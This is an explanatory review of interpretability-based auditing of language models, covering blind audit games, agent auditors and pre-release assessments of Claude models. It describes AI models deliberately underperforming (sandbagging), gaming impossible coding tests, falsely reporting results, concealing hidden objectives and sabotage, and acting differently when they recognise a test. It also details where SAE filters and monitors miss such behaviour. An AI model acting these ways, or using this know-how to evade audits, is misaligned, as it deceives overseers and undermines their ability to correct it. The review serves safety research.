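When a 100-token response follows 900 tokens of conversation, only a tenth of the difference remains. The earlier text also varies greatly between conversations, which can hide the remaining difference. Subtracting one version of each conversation from the other before testing would have removed most of this variation, but the published code compares the versions as two independent groups. A paired test might therefore have recovered some of the lost signal.

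Averaging activations before passing them to the SAE loses further information, because a latent's threshold then applies to the average. Suppose a latent's net input, including its bias, is 50 on one token and −1 on each of the other 99. If each token is encoded separately, the latent fires once at a strength of 50, and its mean activation is 0.5. If the activations are averaged first, its net input is $(50-99)/100 = -0.49$, so it appears not to have fired. Ranking latents by their mean activation would at least give it a nonzero score. A model that lies in one sentence of a long and otherwise honest answer could easily produce this pattern. An auditor could avoid the problem by encoding each token separately and looking at each latent's maximum activation.

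The analysis included no steering or ablation, so it is unknown whether any of the 43 latents help the model conceal its objective. The latents are also hard to use without the dataset that revealed them. An auditor who saw activation in a latent for the phrase "As an AI language model" would probably not suspect a hidden objective.

### An auditor without deceptive examples

Auditors usually don't have thousands of confessions to compare with concealments, so they may search for latents by label instead. If a latent labelled as deception doesn't fire, that is only weak evidence of honesty. Suppose the latent fires on 10% of deceptive transcripts and 1% of honest ones, and an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a given transcript is deceptive. If the latent doesn't fire, that probability should fall only to about 9%. The auditor also can't measure the 10% firing rate without deceptive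 transcripts, so in practice nobody would know how far to lower the probability.

A better approach is to create examples by telling the model to lie. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso found two useful latents for their game this way. But the results of Moustafa and colleagues suggest that what is learned from instructed lies doesn't transfer reliably to other kinds. Some of their classifiers were systematically wrong on a new kind of lie. When the model denied hazardous knowledge, a simple classifier on the latents of the response itself had an AUROC of 0.31, so it usually rated honest answers as more deceptive than dishonest ones.

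Descriptions can help with transfer if they are based on deceptive text. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) used principal components, the directions along which a model's activations vary most, instead of SAE latents. They recorded Llama 3.1 8B's activations on role-played deception and showed a language model the examples at both extremes of each direction. The language model described each direction and rated how well it was likely to generalise. Yoo and Skapars then trained a classifier using only the 19 directions with the highest rating.

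On reports by a trader who had used inside information, this raised the AUROC from 0.706 to 0.881. The best selection found using examples from that task reached 0.929. On sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms, the AUROC rose only from 0.606 to 0.662, compared with 0.832 for the best selection. An auditor using this approach needs examples of some kind of deception, but they don't have to be of the kind under investigation. The approach works less well the more the two kinds differ, and an auditor can't check how much they differ without knowing what the model is hiding.

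A detector can also have a high AUROC and still miss many lies. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports a classifier that detects falsification by AI agents with an AUROC of 0.979. It catches 57% of the deceptive cases when the threshold is set to give false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, but only 19% when the threshold is set for 1%. Even at the stricter setting, a million neutral turns would produce about 10,000 false alarms. To choose between these thresholds, an auditor needs to know how many lies each would miss, and measuring that again requires examples of lies.

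## Two blind audits of models with planted behaviour

In most of these deception studies, the researchers already knew what the model was doing. Even the analyst who found latents for concealment started from thousands of labelled responses. A blind audit, in which one group plants a behaviour in a model and another has to find it, is a fairer test of whether latents can reveal something unexpected. Two such audits with human auditors had very different results. In one, a dictionary of latents led an auditor to a hidden objective within 90 minutes. In the other, the auditors misjudged most of the models, and a later analysis with SAEs gave only ambiguous clues.

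### An objective to please the reward model

Developers often train chat models with the help of a reward model, a second network that predicts how highly people would rate a response. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, gave a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku a hidden objective: to do whatever it believed reward models rate highly, even when users would not want it. (Samuel Marks also worked on sparse feature circuits.)

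Marks and colleagues first trained the model on about 520,000 documents about a fictional Oxford study that had supposedly discovered 52 biases in reward models. According to these documents, reward models give higher scores to recipes that include chocolate, responses that add unrequested film recommendations, and text that puts atomic numbers after the names of chemical elements. They then trained the model to act on 47 of the biases. It also began to act on the other five more often, so it seems to have learned the general objective and not just the 47 behaviours. It rarely revealed the objective when asked.

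Four teams investigated the model. To succeed, a team had to trace the odd behaviour to the model's beliefs about reward models and list more than 90% of the biases.

| Team | Access | Researcher-hours until the key discovery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, training data, SAEs | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights, training data, SAEs | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and training data, but no SAEs | 10 |
| 4 | Conversations with the model only | Failed after more than 70 |

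Teams 1 and 2 were originally one team. One member, working from New York, solved the game before most of his Californian colleagues were awake, so the organisers split the team and let the others continue. He had helped train the dictionaries beforehand, and the 1.5 hours presumably don't include that work.

The three successful teams all had the training data. Their copy contained 4.5 million sequences, almost all ordinary text, and about one in 10,000 came from the invented documents. Once a team had found some of these documents, it could get the full list of biases by searching for more or by asking the model. Team 3 wrote openings for the model's answers that read like the model's private notes, and some of the continuations mentioned reward models and an Oxford study. The team planned to search the data for those terms, but first found the documents through a fictional name that kept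 recurring.

Team 4 identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours. It came close at times, as when the model rated its own sycophancy at 8.5 out of 10 on average. If the team had asked about the Oxford study by name, the model would have listed all 52 biases. The game had only four teams, which differed in size and skill, so it can't show how much each kind of access helped. However, access to training data distinguished the teams that succeeded from those that failed, while access to SAEs did not.

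### From a prompt to the documents

Team 1's researcher wrote prompts using the phrase "potentially concerning" behaviours from the instructions. His second prompt was "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors." He ranked the latents by their activation on the full stop at the end and looked at the training texts that most activated each latent in turn. After almost 200 latents, he reached one whose texts were the invented documents about reward models.

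A cap of 100 latents would therefore have hidden the objective from the fastest team. The researcher would have found the latent much sooner on the word "behaviors" than on the full stop. After the game, Marks and colleagues trained an SAE with a million latents. In that SAE, a similar latent ranked 6th on a well-chosen token of the same prompt and 37th when they summed each latent's activation over all tokens.

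Team 2 took a longer route:

1. It chatted with the model and made a list of strange behaviours.
2. It found a latent that fired when the model suddenly changed the subject, for example to recommend a film.
3. It looked at latents with similar decoder directions. One responded to text in angle brackets and led to 44 chat examples, out of about 70,000, in which the organisers had accidentally left labels for the model's private notes.
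4. It used one of these labels to open the model's answers, which revealed more behaviours.
5. It put the behaviours it had found into a single prompt. The eighth most active latent on that prompt was one for reward-model biases.

The similarity search in the third step could in principle find latents that an activity filter would discard, because it compares the latents' directions, not their activations. But the search has to start from a relevant latent, and Team 2 found one because the model's behaviour was visible in ordinary conversation.

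After the game, Marks and colleagues compared ways of ranking latents on short exchanges in which the model acted on one of the biases. Besides activation, they used a steering effect. For a prompt $P$, a completion $C$ and a latent with activation $f(P)$, it is

$$\mathrm{SE}_\alpha = \log p\big(C \mid P;\, f=(1+\alpha)f(P)\big) - \log p\big(C \mid P;\, f=(1-\alpha)f(P)\big)$$

With $\alpha = 4$, this compares the model's probability of writing $C$ when the latent's activation is five times its normal value with the probability when it is minus three times that value. The table gives the best rank of any latent for reward-model biases. A dash means none ranked in the top 100.

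| Behaviour in the exchange | Activation on one chosen token | Activation summed over tokens | Size of steering effect, $\alpha=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic number after "gold" | 13 | 18 | 63 |
| Chocolate in an omelette | 20 | 18 | 5 |
| Exclamation mark in Portuguese | – | 40 | 16 |
| Extra verse about the poem itself | – | 51 | 8 |
| Colour words in Spanish | – | 62 | 30 |
| Compliment in Chinese | – | 27 | 3 |

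Summing worked on all six exchanges, but a cap of 50 would still have lost two of them. Summing probably did better than using a single token because the latents were active at many points in an exchange. A latent that fires on only one trigger token would gain nothing from summing.

The steering effect usually gave better ranks, but Marks and colleagues chose its settings after seeing which ones worked. They also had to ignore its sign, because raising the latent made the behaviour less likely for some biases. Like attribution, the method always gives a silent latent a score of zero.

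### Traces on ordinary prompts

An activity filter would probably not have hidden this objective, because the model pursued it in everyday conversations. On generic chat requests where one of the 47 trained biases applied, the model acted on the bias 37% of the time, compared with 23% for the original Claude 3.5 Haiku. For the five biases the model had only read about, the rates were 45% and 17%.

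The latents were active even when the conversation didn't involve a bias. Marks and colleagues ran the model on 100 generic requests and looked at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Of the million latents, 83 fired on this marker in more than 90% of the conversations. Two of the 83 were latents for reward-model biases, which fired in 96% and 91% of the conversations. An auditor who kept only the latents that fired on the marker this often would have had a short list that included two related to the objective.

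They thought of this method only after noticing that one of the latents often fired on the marker, so a blind auditor might not have tried it. Checking the same latents in a version of Haiku without the objective would also help, because a latent for documents about AI assistants might fire at the start of any assistant's reply.

The common filters would treat the latent differently depending on the text used to measure its frequency. If conversations average 400 tokens, a latent that fires on the marker in 96% of them has a frequency of at least 0.24%. That is nearly five times Winnicki and colleagues' minimum and well below Deng and colleagues' 1% ceiling. The latent could be much rarer in the training data given to the teams. If it fired on one token in each of 50 invented documents and nowhere else, its frequency would be one in 500,000. Ge and colleagues' filter would only just keep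 it, and Winnicki and colleagues' filter would remove it unless it fired 250 times as often.

By Templeton and colleagues' rule, a frequency of one in 500,000 would also be just enough for a dictionary with a million live latents to learn the concept. The teams had trained their SAEs on all the data provided, of which 3.4% was chat. Marks and colleagues later found, to their surprise, that SAEs trained without the chat learned better latents for reward-model biases. They suggest that even a little chat may cause separate facets of the assistant to merge into one general "Assistant" latent. Their finding is hard to reconcile with the refusal experiment of Kissane and colleagues, in which chat text helped a great deal. The results may differ because the invented documents described the objective in prose, whereas refusals occur mostly in chats.

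### A cheaper search

Team 1's success is weaker evidence for SAEs than it first appears, because Marks and colleagues also found invented documents without using an SAE. They searched the training data with a small embedding model, which turns texts into vectors so that similar texts lie close together. An invented document was the 20th result when the query was Team 1's prompt and the first result when it was Team 2's final prompt.

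This search doesn't use the model under audit, so it can't reveal what the model has learned. Team 1's latent may have worked the same way, by matching a sentence about AI misbehaviour with documents about AI misbehaviour. The better evidence for SAEs comes from prompts on which the search failed. When the query was an example of a biased response and did not mention AI, the search usually found nothing useful, but the summed activations still put a relevant latent in the top 62. The latents on the assistant's marker are also better evidence, because the marker has no meaning for a search engine to match. In both cases the model must have connected the ordinary conversation with what it had learned about reward models.

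Access to SAEs did not guarantee success either. Before the game, one researcher with the same access as Teams 1 and 2 tested a prototype of the model and had not found the objective after nine hours.

Every route through SAEs also depended on having the invented documents. In this game, the text that activated the latents stated the objective explicitly. With a corpus of ordinary text, the same latents might have fired most strongly on news articles about AI research, and an auditor would have had little reason to look at them more closely. Marks and colleagues expect that real objectives will often arise from many scattered influences, with no document that describes them.

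### Five models, two of them sandbagging

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder game that researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic ran together. The auditors received five models and their results on tests of reasoning, coding, science, hacking and tic-tac-toe. They had to decide which models were sandbagging, and on which tests. Two models were sandbagging. A secret password raised each one's score by at least ten percentage points on at least one test, which proved that it could do better.

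To reach a correct verdict, the auditors had to put the probability of sandbagging at 90% or more for a sandbagger and at 50% or less for a benign model. In the first phase, they had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try different prompts and examine activations. In the second, they had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models.

| Model | Truth | Auditors' probability, phase 1 | Phase 2 |
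|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

The auditors were therefore right about one model in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase, they wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". Even their correct verdict on Oak was partly luck, because they thought it more likely to be sandbagging on a reasoning test (92%) than on the hacking challenges (75%), and it was sandbagging only on the hacking challenges. Taylor and colleagues suspect that the auditors exaggerated their confidence to meet the 90% threshold, but that would not explain why they suspected the wrong models.

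Yew, the most telling false alarm, was a copy of Llama 3.1 8B with extra layers that did nothing. The auditors had the original as a reference model they knew to be benign. Because Yew looked larger, they expected it to be more capable and took its ordinary mistakes for deliberate ones.

Activations gave better evidence than transcripts in the first phase. The auditors had trained linear probes on activations recorded while each model pretended to be honest or dishonest. The probes correctly gave Cedar high scores on many tests. But they also fired on harmless habits that the organisers had given some models, such as overusing double negatives, and the auditors did not trust the probes over the transcripts.

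In the second phase, the auditors trained models on a single correct answer and watched for a jump in performance. Cedar improved so much that they changed their minds about it. The same training raised the score of Baobab, a benign model, by ten points on science questions, so a jump did not prove sandbagging. They ran out of time to try this on the hacking challenges and lowered their suspicion of Oak. In a later test, Oak's score on those challenges rose by 35 points.

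In an earlier trial game, the same methods had worked fairly well. The auditors caught one of two sandbaggers, had moderate suspicions about the other, and raised no false alarms on three benign models. Those benign models had no distracting habits, and a low rate of false alarms on such models is weak evidence of how well an audit will work on stranger ones.

### Errors, hedging and refusal

Nobody used SAEs during the game, because training one for each model would have taken too much time. Afterwards, once they knew the answers, Taylor and colleagues examined Cedar and Oak with Goodfire's SAE for Llama 3.3 70B, which both models derive from. They did not examine the three benign models, so they did not directly measure how many false alarms SAEs would have produced.

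They looked at the latents that fired most strongly and most often on the tests and on Alpaca, a set of harmless everyday requests. In Cedar and Oak, these included latents labelled as relating to programming errors, hedging and refusal. The original Llama had fewer of these among its top latents and more with labels about step-by-step reasoning. This suggests that hidden behaviour can show up in latents that are active on ordinary data, which an activity filter would keep.

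The evidence is weaker for Cedar, however, because it underperformed so broadly that it may have done so on the Alpaca requests too. Oak sandbagged only on hacking challenges, so anything unusual in its response to everyday requests would be a better example of a trace. But Oak also had distracting habits, and some of its top latents reflected those.

One latent shows how fragile such comparisons are. Its label was about the assistant acknowledging that its information might be incorrect, and it seemed more active on the tests in Cedar than in the original Llama. This was true only after Taylor and colleagues had adjusted for a difference on Alpaca:

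$$\tilde a_{\text{test}} = a_{\text{test}}^{\text{Cedar}} + \big(m_{\text{Alpaca}}^{\text{Llama}} - m_{\text{Alpaca}}^{\text{Cedar}}\big)$$

Here $a$ is the latent's activation and $m$ is its median. On Alpaca, the latent was 1.01 units less active in Cedar than in Llama, so the adjustment raised Cedar's test scores by that amount. Suppose a latent's activation on the tests is 2 in both models, but its activation on Alpaca is 1 in Cedar and 2 in Llama. The adjustment makes Cedar's test activation look higher, although the models differ only on Alpaca.

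The adjustment is reasonable if Cedar's activations are lower everywhere for some unrelated reason, but there is no independent evidence of that. The latent's activation also tracked the amount of sandbagging only weakly, and the latent was not among the top ones that an auditor would have read. An activity filter on everyday requests would have been more likely to drop it in Cedar than in the original model, so planted behaviour can also show up on ordinary data as a latent that is less active than usual.

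The original Llama would also have looked suspicious. Its most active latent on the tests was labelled as explaining why the model could not fulfil an unethical request, though the model had refused nothing. This latent was not among the model's top 20 on Alpaca, so an auditor could have taken it as a sign that the model behaves differently under test.

Suppose such false alarms are common, and a suspicious label appears near the top of the list for 80% of benign models and 90% of sandbagging ones. If two of five models are sandbagging, finding such a label should raise the probability an auditor assigns to a model sandbagging only from 40% to 43%. The real rates are unknown. Taylor and colleagues did not ablate or steer with any of the latents, and they remained divided on whether SAEs would have helped.

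### Why the games ended differently

| | Reward-model game | Sandbagging game |
|---|---|---|
| Models | One, with a planted objective | Five, two of them sandbagging |
| What the auditors knew | To look for concerning behaviour and its cause | To look for underperformance on particular tests |
| Training data | Available to three of the four teams | Not available |
| False alarms | No benign model to accuse | Three of three benign models, then two of three |
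| Text used to train the SAE | The audited model's own training data | General chats, with activations from the original Llama |
| Text on which researchers read latents | Prompts about AI behaviour and examples of odd responses | Test questions and everyday requests |
| SAE analysis | During the game, by blind auditors | Afterwards, by researchers who knew the answers |

The sandbagging auditors knew much more precisely what to look for and still did worse. Their main problem was therefore that they couldn't confirm or reject their hypothesis, whereas auditors in many of the earlier examples were limited by not having one. In the reward-model game, a single invented document was enough to settle the question, because no model without the planted behaviour would have been trained on thousands of texts about the same fictional study. The sandbagging auditors had only differences of degree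 to go on, such as a slightly odd mistake or a somewhat elevated probe score.

False alarms also had different consequences in the two games. In the reward-model game, several teams followed wrong leads but lost only time. Two teams investigated why the model gave the year as 2025, and some searched for secret messages in the numbers it often quoted. In the sandbagging game, the auditors had to give a verdict on every model, so each unresolved suspicion became a false accusation.

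Neither game tested the worst case for an activity filter, which is a latent that never activates during the analysis. The first model pursued its objective in everyday conversation, and the sandbaggers underperformed on the same tests that were available to the auditors. The sandbagging game did include a password, but unlike a backdoor trigger, it switched the hidden behaviour off rather than on.

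### Blind audits by AI agents

Human auditors can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025) describes AI agents that can take their place and repeat an audit many times. In *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues used this approach to compare SAEs with other tools. They planted each of 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B in four ways, which gave 56 models. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, investigated each of these models 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses each time, and an investigation counted as a success if any of them was right.

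| Tools given to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation only | 35.5% |
| Plus batches of text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Plus batches of simulated user messages | 53.2% |
| Plus batches of answers with prewritten openings | 51.6% |
| Plus steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

With the three best tools, a second AI system wrote many varied inputs and the agent read the model's responses. None of the three used the model's internals. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model. Sheshadri and colleagues averaged the results of the five tools that did use internals, including SAEs. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing, these tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger training, they lowered it by three to four percentage points.

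The SAE tool applied several filters before the agent saw any results. Sheshadri and colleagues ran each model on 50 generic questions, such as "What is your goal?", and kept the 50 most active latents on each token. An AI system then removed latents for grammar and other low-level patterns and scored how well the remaining latents on each token fitted a common theme. The tool discarded tokens that scored below 0.4.

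These filters were sensible because the raw lists were too long and noisy for the agent, but they would make a trigger harder to find. Even if the 50 questions contained the trigger, the tool would discard the token if a single trigger latent fired among unrelated latents, because the latents would have no common theme.

The tool seems to have helped with one behaviour, scepticism about AI regulation. On a version of the model that had learned this from documents, the agent succeeded in 8 of 16 runs with SAEs and 1 of 16 without them. With the SAE, the agent saw latents for AI governance and criticism of government, then asked the model about specific laws. If SAEs made no difference, a gap this large in either direction would arise by chance in under 2% of comparisons, though this is weaker evidence because the result was picked from 56 models. The SAE probably did help, because the latents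 were so closely related to the topic. The agent did better with two of the tools that only sampled text, succeeding in 15 of 16 runs.

A behaviour called contextual optimism is closer to a backdoor. The model gave only positive feedback to users who said they worked at Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. None of the tools that used the model's internals helped to find this. With batches of simulated user messages, the agent found it in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another. When the model had to write the user's side of a conversation, it invented users from Anthropic and so produced its own trigger. The latents came from questions that didn't mention an employer, so the relevant ones may have been inactive, or active but indistinguishable from the rest.

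Even clear evidence did not always help the agent. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. The SAE tool returned latents for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and never tried an impossible problem. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that an agent must pick the latents that matter from a long list without knowing what it is looking for. A stronger agent might do this better, and might also make better use of the other tools.

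People may still be needed for the final judgement. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter version of the audit Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work, without training them to hide it, and added two benign models. An AI agent produced about 2,100 test conversations, and a human auditor classified all five models correctly within two hours without using SAEs.

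The agent's summary report and average scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had usually flagged the incriminating conversations of the other two, but these were lost among many milder problems in its averages and summary. The human found both by reading the highest-scoring conversations. As with latents, ranking by the maximum value revealed evidence that averaging had hidden.

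## Feature analysis in pre-release assessments of frontier models

In a pre-release assessment, unlike in these games, nobody knows what faults the model has, or whether it has any. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the 2025 report on that model's testing, describes what Anthropic believes was the first audit of a frontier model's internals before release. Anthropic's other alignment tests looked only at behaviour, and it was concerned that such tests might miss subtle faults in more capable models.

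### Latents that changed during training

Anthropic trained an SAE on a middle layer of Sonnet 4.5, using a snapshot of the model from post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The researchers then ran an early post-training snapshot and the final model on several sets of prompts and ranked each latent by how much its average activation per token had changed:

$$\Delta_i = \bar a_i^{\,\text{final}} - \bar a_i^{\,\text{early}}$$

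Four of the eight datasets tested for misbehaviour, using computer-generated scenarios that tempt the model to do something wrong (honeypots) and scenarios about blackmail, research sabotage and financial crime. Two others covered sycophancy and the model's opinions. The remaining two, random pretraining documents and generic chat questions, served mainly as controls.

Ranking latents by how much their response changes between the two snapshots suits an audit for unknown faults because auditors don't have to specify the fault in advance. Latents that respond to the ordinary content of a prompt should also rank low, because they should respond about equally in both snapshots.

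Anthropic published the ten latents that increased most on each of six sets. These 60 entries have about 45 different labels. One latent is numbered 1,016,802, so the dictionary presumably contained more than a million latents. The table gives the ranks of some latents on the four misbehaviour sets, with a dash where a latent was not in the top ten.

| Label of the latent | Honeypots | Blackmail | Research sabotage | Financial crime |
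|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake or suspicious content | 1 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Machine-generated text | 9 | 1 | 8 | – |
| Rationalism and AI safety | – | 2 | – | 9 |
| Fictional content and entities | – | 7 | – | – |
| Sexual roleplay | – | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| Colons after field names in JSON (a data format) | 6 | – | 4 | 4 |

Anthropic singled out the first four and concluded that the model had come to represent these scenarios more strongly as artificial. The honeypot result is the least ambiguous because the researchers measured activations only on the prompts. For the other three sets, they also included the model's responses, so a latent's activation could have increased simply because the final model more often wrote that it was being tested.

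Picking these four was a matter of judgement. The latent that increased most on the financial-crime scenarios had a human-written label about sexual roleplay, and Anthropic does not discuss this latent. It may respond to roleplay in general, which would fit the conclusion, but readers cannot check this.

Anthropic found no latents related to deception or secrecy, but it calls the experiments "far from airtight" and does not treat the result as proof that the model lacks such motives. Ranking latents by change, like ranking them by activity, misses a latent whose trigger is absent from the prompts. It can also miss a backdoor acquired during pretraining, as in the Gaperon models, because the trigger latent may fire equally strongly before and after post-training. The latent would then rank near the middle of the list even if the prompts contained the trigger.

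The SAE might have no latent for a feature that the model learned after the snapshot used to train the SAE. Anthropic checked that reconstruction error and sparsity stayed stable across snapshots, but these averages are weak evidence about rare features.

The main finding was also visible without an SAE. In more than 80% of honeypot trials, the final model said it was being tested, and Anthropic had already seen such remarks become more common during training. The latents therefore matched the behaviour, which is some evidence that the method works, but not that it would find a fault that doesn't show in behaviour.

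### Steering the model away from suspicion

The latents were more useful for testing whether the model behaved well because it recognised the tests. To find out, Anthropic subtracted directions related to fakeness and testing from the activations at every token:

$$x' = x - c\,\bar n\,\frac{d_i}{\lVert d_i\rVert}$$

Here $\bar n$ is the average length of the residual-stream vector at that layer, and $c$ sets the strength, which the researchers tuned by hand. They used the four latents above and six others found less systematically, for example by looking at which latents fired when the model said it was being tested. They also tried four directions made by subtracting the activations on one short prompt from those on another, such as "The following is a real scenario" from "The following is a fictional scenario".

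| Test | Model said it was a test | Misaligned actions without steering | Highest rate with steering | Claude Sonnet 4, without steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 8–9% | About 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | A few per cent | Over 40% |
| Financial crime | 10% | 0% | 0% | Not reported |

On the honeypots, every direction made the model mention testing less often, but most raised the rate of misaligned actions to no more than 5%, and some left it at zero. Ten random latents at the same strength produced no misaligned actions. This is a fairer control than the one Lim and colleagues used, because this kind of steering has an effect even when a latent is inactive. One or two misaligned actions in 100 could be chance for any single direction, but the random latents produced none in what were presumably about 1,000 trials in total.

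The steering may have removed more than the suspicion of being tested. The latent for fake or suspicious content also promotes the word "fraud", and many of the scenarios invite the model to cover up wrongdoing. Without this latent, a model might fail to notice the wrongdoing as well as the test. In one longer test, the steered model used data marked "do not use" while writing that this broke the rules, so it did notice in that case. Anthropic thinks a related explanation, that the directions mix evaluation awareness with ethics, is unlikely but can't rule it out.

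The latents also explained little of the natural variation in the model's behavior. The early snapshot misbehaved occasionally, and Anthropic tried to predict from the latents which of 1,000 of its responses to the honeypots would be misaligned. Among responses that did not mention testing, the predictions were only slightly better than chance.

Anthropic notes that its alignment tests included no non-English conversations and no images. It adds that even a perfect understanding of the model's behaviour in contrived tests would not be enough to predict its behaviour in real use.

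### Starting from a known fault

Finding the relevant features is much easier when a developer has already seen the fault. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, OpenAI researchers compared models before and after training that made them misbehave. They ranked latents by how much their average activation shifted on prompts known to bring out the misbehaviour. The researchers only needed latents that explained a difference they could see in the answers, and they could use steering to confirm whether the latents did.

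*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) adds a control to this approach. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of a model on bad advice and another on harmless text from the same domain, then compared the two. If both copies learned more about medicine, for example, the latents for medicine would increase in both and cancel out. In each domain, the researchers took the 200 latents with the largest increases, and the 200 with the largest decreases as candidates for steering a misaligned model back toward alignment. They then read the latents' descriptions and made a selection by hand, giving priority to latents that ranked highly in several domains.

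A harmless copy of the model would also be useful in a pre-release audit, but the developer of a new model usually has no version that differs only in lacking the unknown fault. An early snapshot is a poor substitute because many other things change during post-training. Prioritizing latents that recur across domains makes sense for emergent misalignment, but it would rank the relevant latent lower when a fault appears in only one situation.

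Decreases in latent activity are worth examining in either setting. During Sonnet 4.5's post-training, a latent for mystical and often harmful AI personas became less active on the honeypots, as did one for jailbreaks that describe misaligned AIs. Anthropic interprets these decreases as a sign of real improvement, which an auditor who looked only at increases would have missed.

Anthropic's later work with SAEs also started partly from known incidents. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic gave only to selected partners, includes analyses of overly aggressive actions and of two kinds of cover-up, one involving a workaround for missing permissions and the other involving access to the correct answer to a task. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of these methods, the SAE read a layer about two thirds of the way through the model, and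 the researchers used gradient attribution to identify latents that mattered causally. Some of the latents had labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion".

Attribution is probably a good way to explain an incident, since it favours latents that influenced the action over those that were merely active. It can't reveal a fault that played no part in the incident. Anthropic also monitored internal activations on a large scale during reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. Transcripts from this training cover far more situations than a handful of incidents, but someone still has to decide which activations to watch for.

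### Text descriptions in place of latents

Anthropic has since added a tool that has no dictionary. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduces a pair of models that translate an activation into text and back:

$$x \;\longrightarrow\; \text{description} \;\longrightarrow\; \hat x$$

Two models start as copies of the model under study. One writes a description of the activation $x$, and the other tries to rebuild $x$ from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that lead to an accurate reconstruction, so the text has to carry information about the activation.

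Because the tool has no dictionary, no latent can be missing or fail an activity filter, and nobody has to label anything. But the tool describes only activations that the model produced on some text, so, like an SAE, it can miss a concept whose trigger is absent from that text. It can also leave out a rare concept without making the average reconstruction much worse, as an SAE can.

Descriptions can also be wrong. They sometimes mention phrases that are not in the text, which a reader can check, but false claims about the model's reasoning are much harder to detect. Anthropic therefore looks for themes that recur across many descriptions and tries to confirm them by other methods.

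The tool did better than SAEs at one blind task. Anthropic reused the version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with the hidden objective of pleasing reward models, but withheld the training data from the auditor and trained the tools only on generic text. The auditor found the objective in 12% to 15% of attempts with the new tool and in less than 3% without it, even with other interpretability tools. The low rate without it supports the suspicion that SAEs succeeded in the original game largely because they helped the auditors find the invented documents. But even with the new tool, the auditor failed at least 85% of the time, although the objective affected dozens of everyday behaviours.

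The tool writes hundreds of tokens (words or word fragments) to describe each activation. At 300 tokens per description, describing every activation at one layer of a 10,000-token transcript would take 3 million tokens. The amount of text required again limits how many activations can be described, so a person or another model has to choose which transcripts and tokens to examine.

For Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1, an investigator based on Claude searched transcripts for places where the descriptions differed from what the model wrote or went beyond it. Claude then grouped the findings, and people reviewed the groups. The findings included cases of the model leaving out a caveat it seemed to consider important, treating the user as having approved an action when the user had not, and deciding on a harmful action before reasoning about whether to take it.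 Anthropic found nothing in them that indicated significant misalignment.

In one example, the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that the new version "wins decisively" in its runs, although it had no tools for running code. The descriptions at those tokens referred to an invented account of an experiment, which suggests that the model represented the claim as false and was not simply confused. A careful reader could have spotted the false claim from the transcript, but could not have told whether the model represented it as false.

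The choice of transcripts limits what such an analysis can find. Anthropic used transcripts that its behavioural monitoring had flagged as concerning, so the investigator would probably never have seen one in which a hidden motive produced normal-looking behaviour. Analyses of internals are supposed to catch such motives. All the activations also came from an early snapshot, so the analysis could not detect faults that appeared later in training.

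Anthropic relied on behaviour alone to check for sandbagging. It examined 500 transcripts from tests related to chemical and biological weapons and 300 from cybersecurity tests, and found no signs of sandbagging. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in his review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, that the card for the next version, Mythos 5.2, again has a section on model internals.

### Tests that a model recognises

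Evaluation awareness makes any choice of prompts less reliable. In its June 2026 assessment of Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic wrote that the model's internal representations appeared to largely distinguish evaluations from real use. The text descriptions also suggested evaluation awareness in other Claude models, on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, but in less than 1% of ordinary conversations from users who had allowed Anthropic to use their data.

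An analysis dataset can look like real use to a researcher and still activate different features than real use does. If a latent for an unwanted behaviour fires only when the model represents the situation as real, it could fail to fire on any honeypot. The steering experiments on Sonnet 4.5 offer a partial remedy. Suppressing the latents that represent a situation as fake changes how the model processes the same prompts, so researchers could record which latents then become active. More directly, researchers could look for latents that fire in real conversations but never in tests.

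### What an outside audit should disclose

Outside auditors may soon have to judge this kind of evidence. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have until 31 December 2026 to form internal teams and hire external auditors to monitor the safety of their models, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026). The deadline implements a voluntary accord with the White House, and there is no penalty for missing it. The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies also set dates in January for control standards. None of the reported terms appears to require evidence from model internals, so an auditor could apparently meet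 them with behavioural tests alone.

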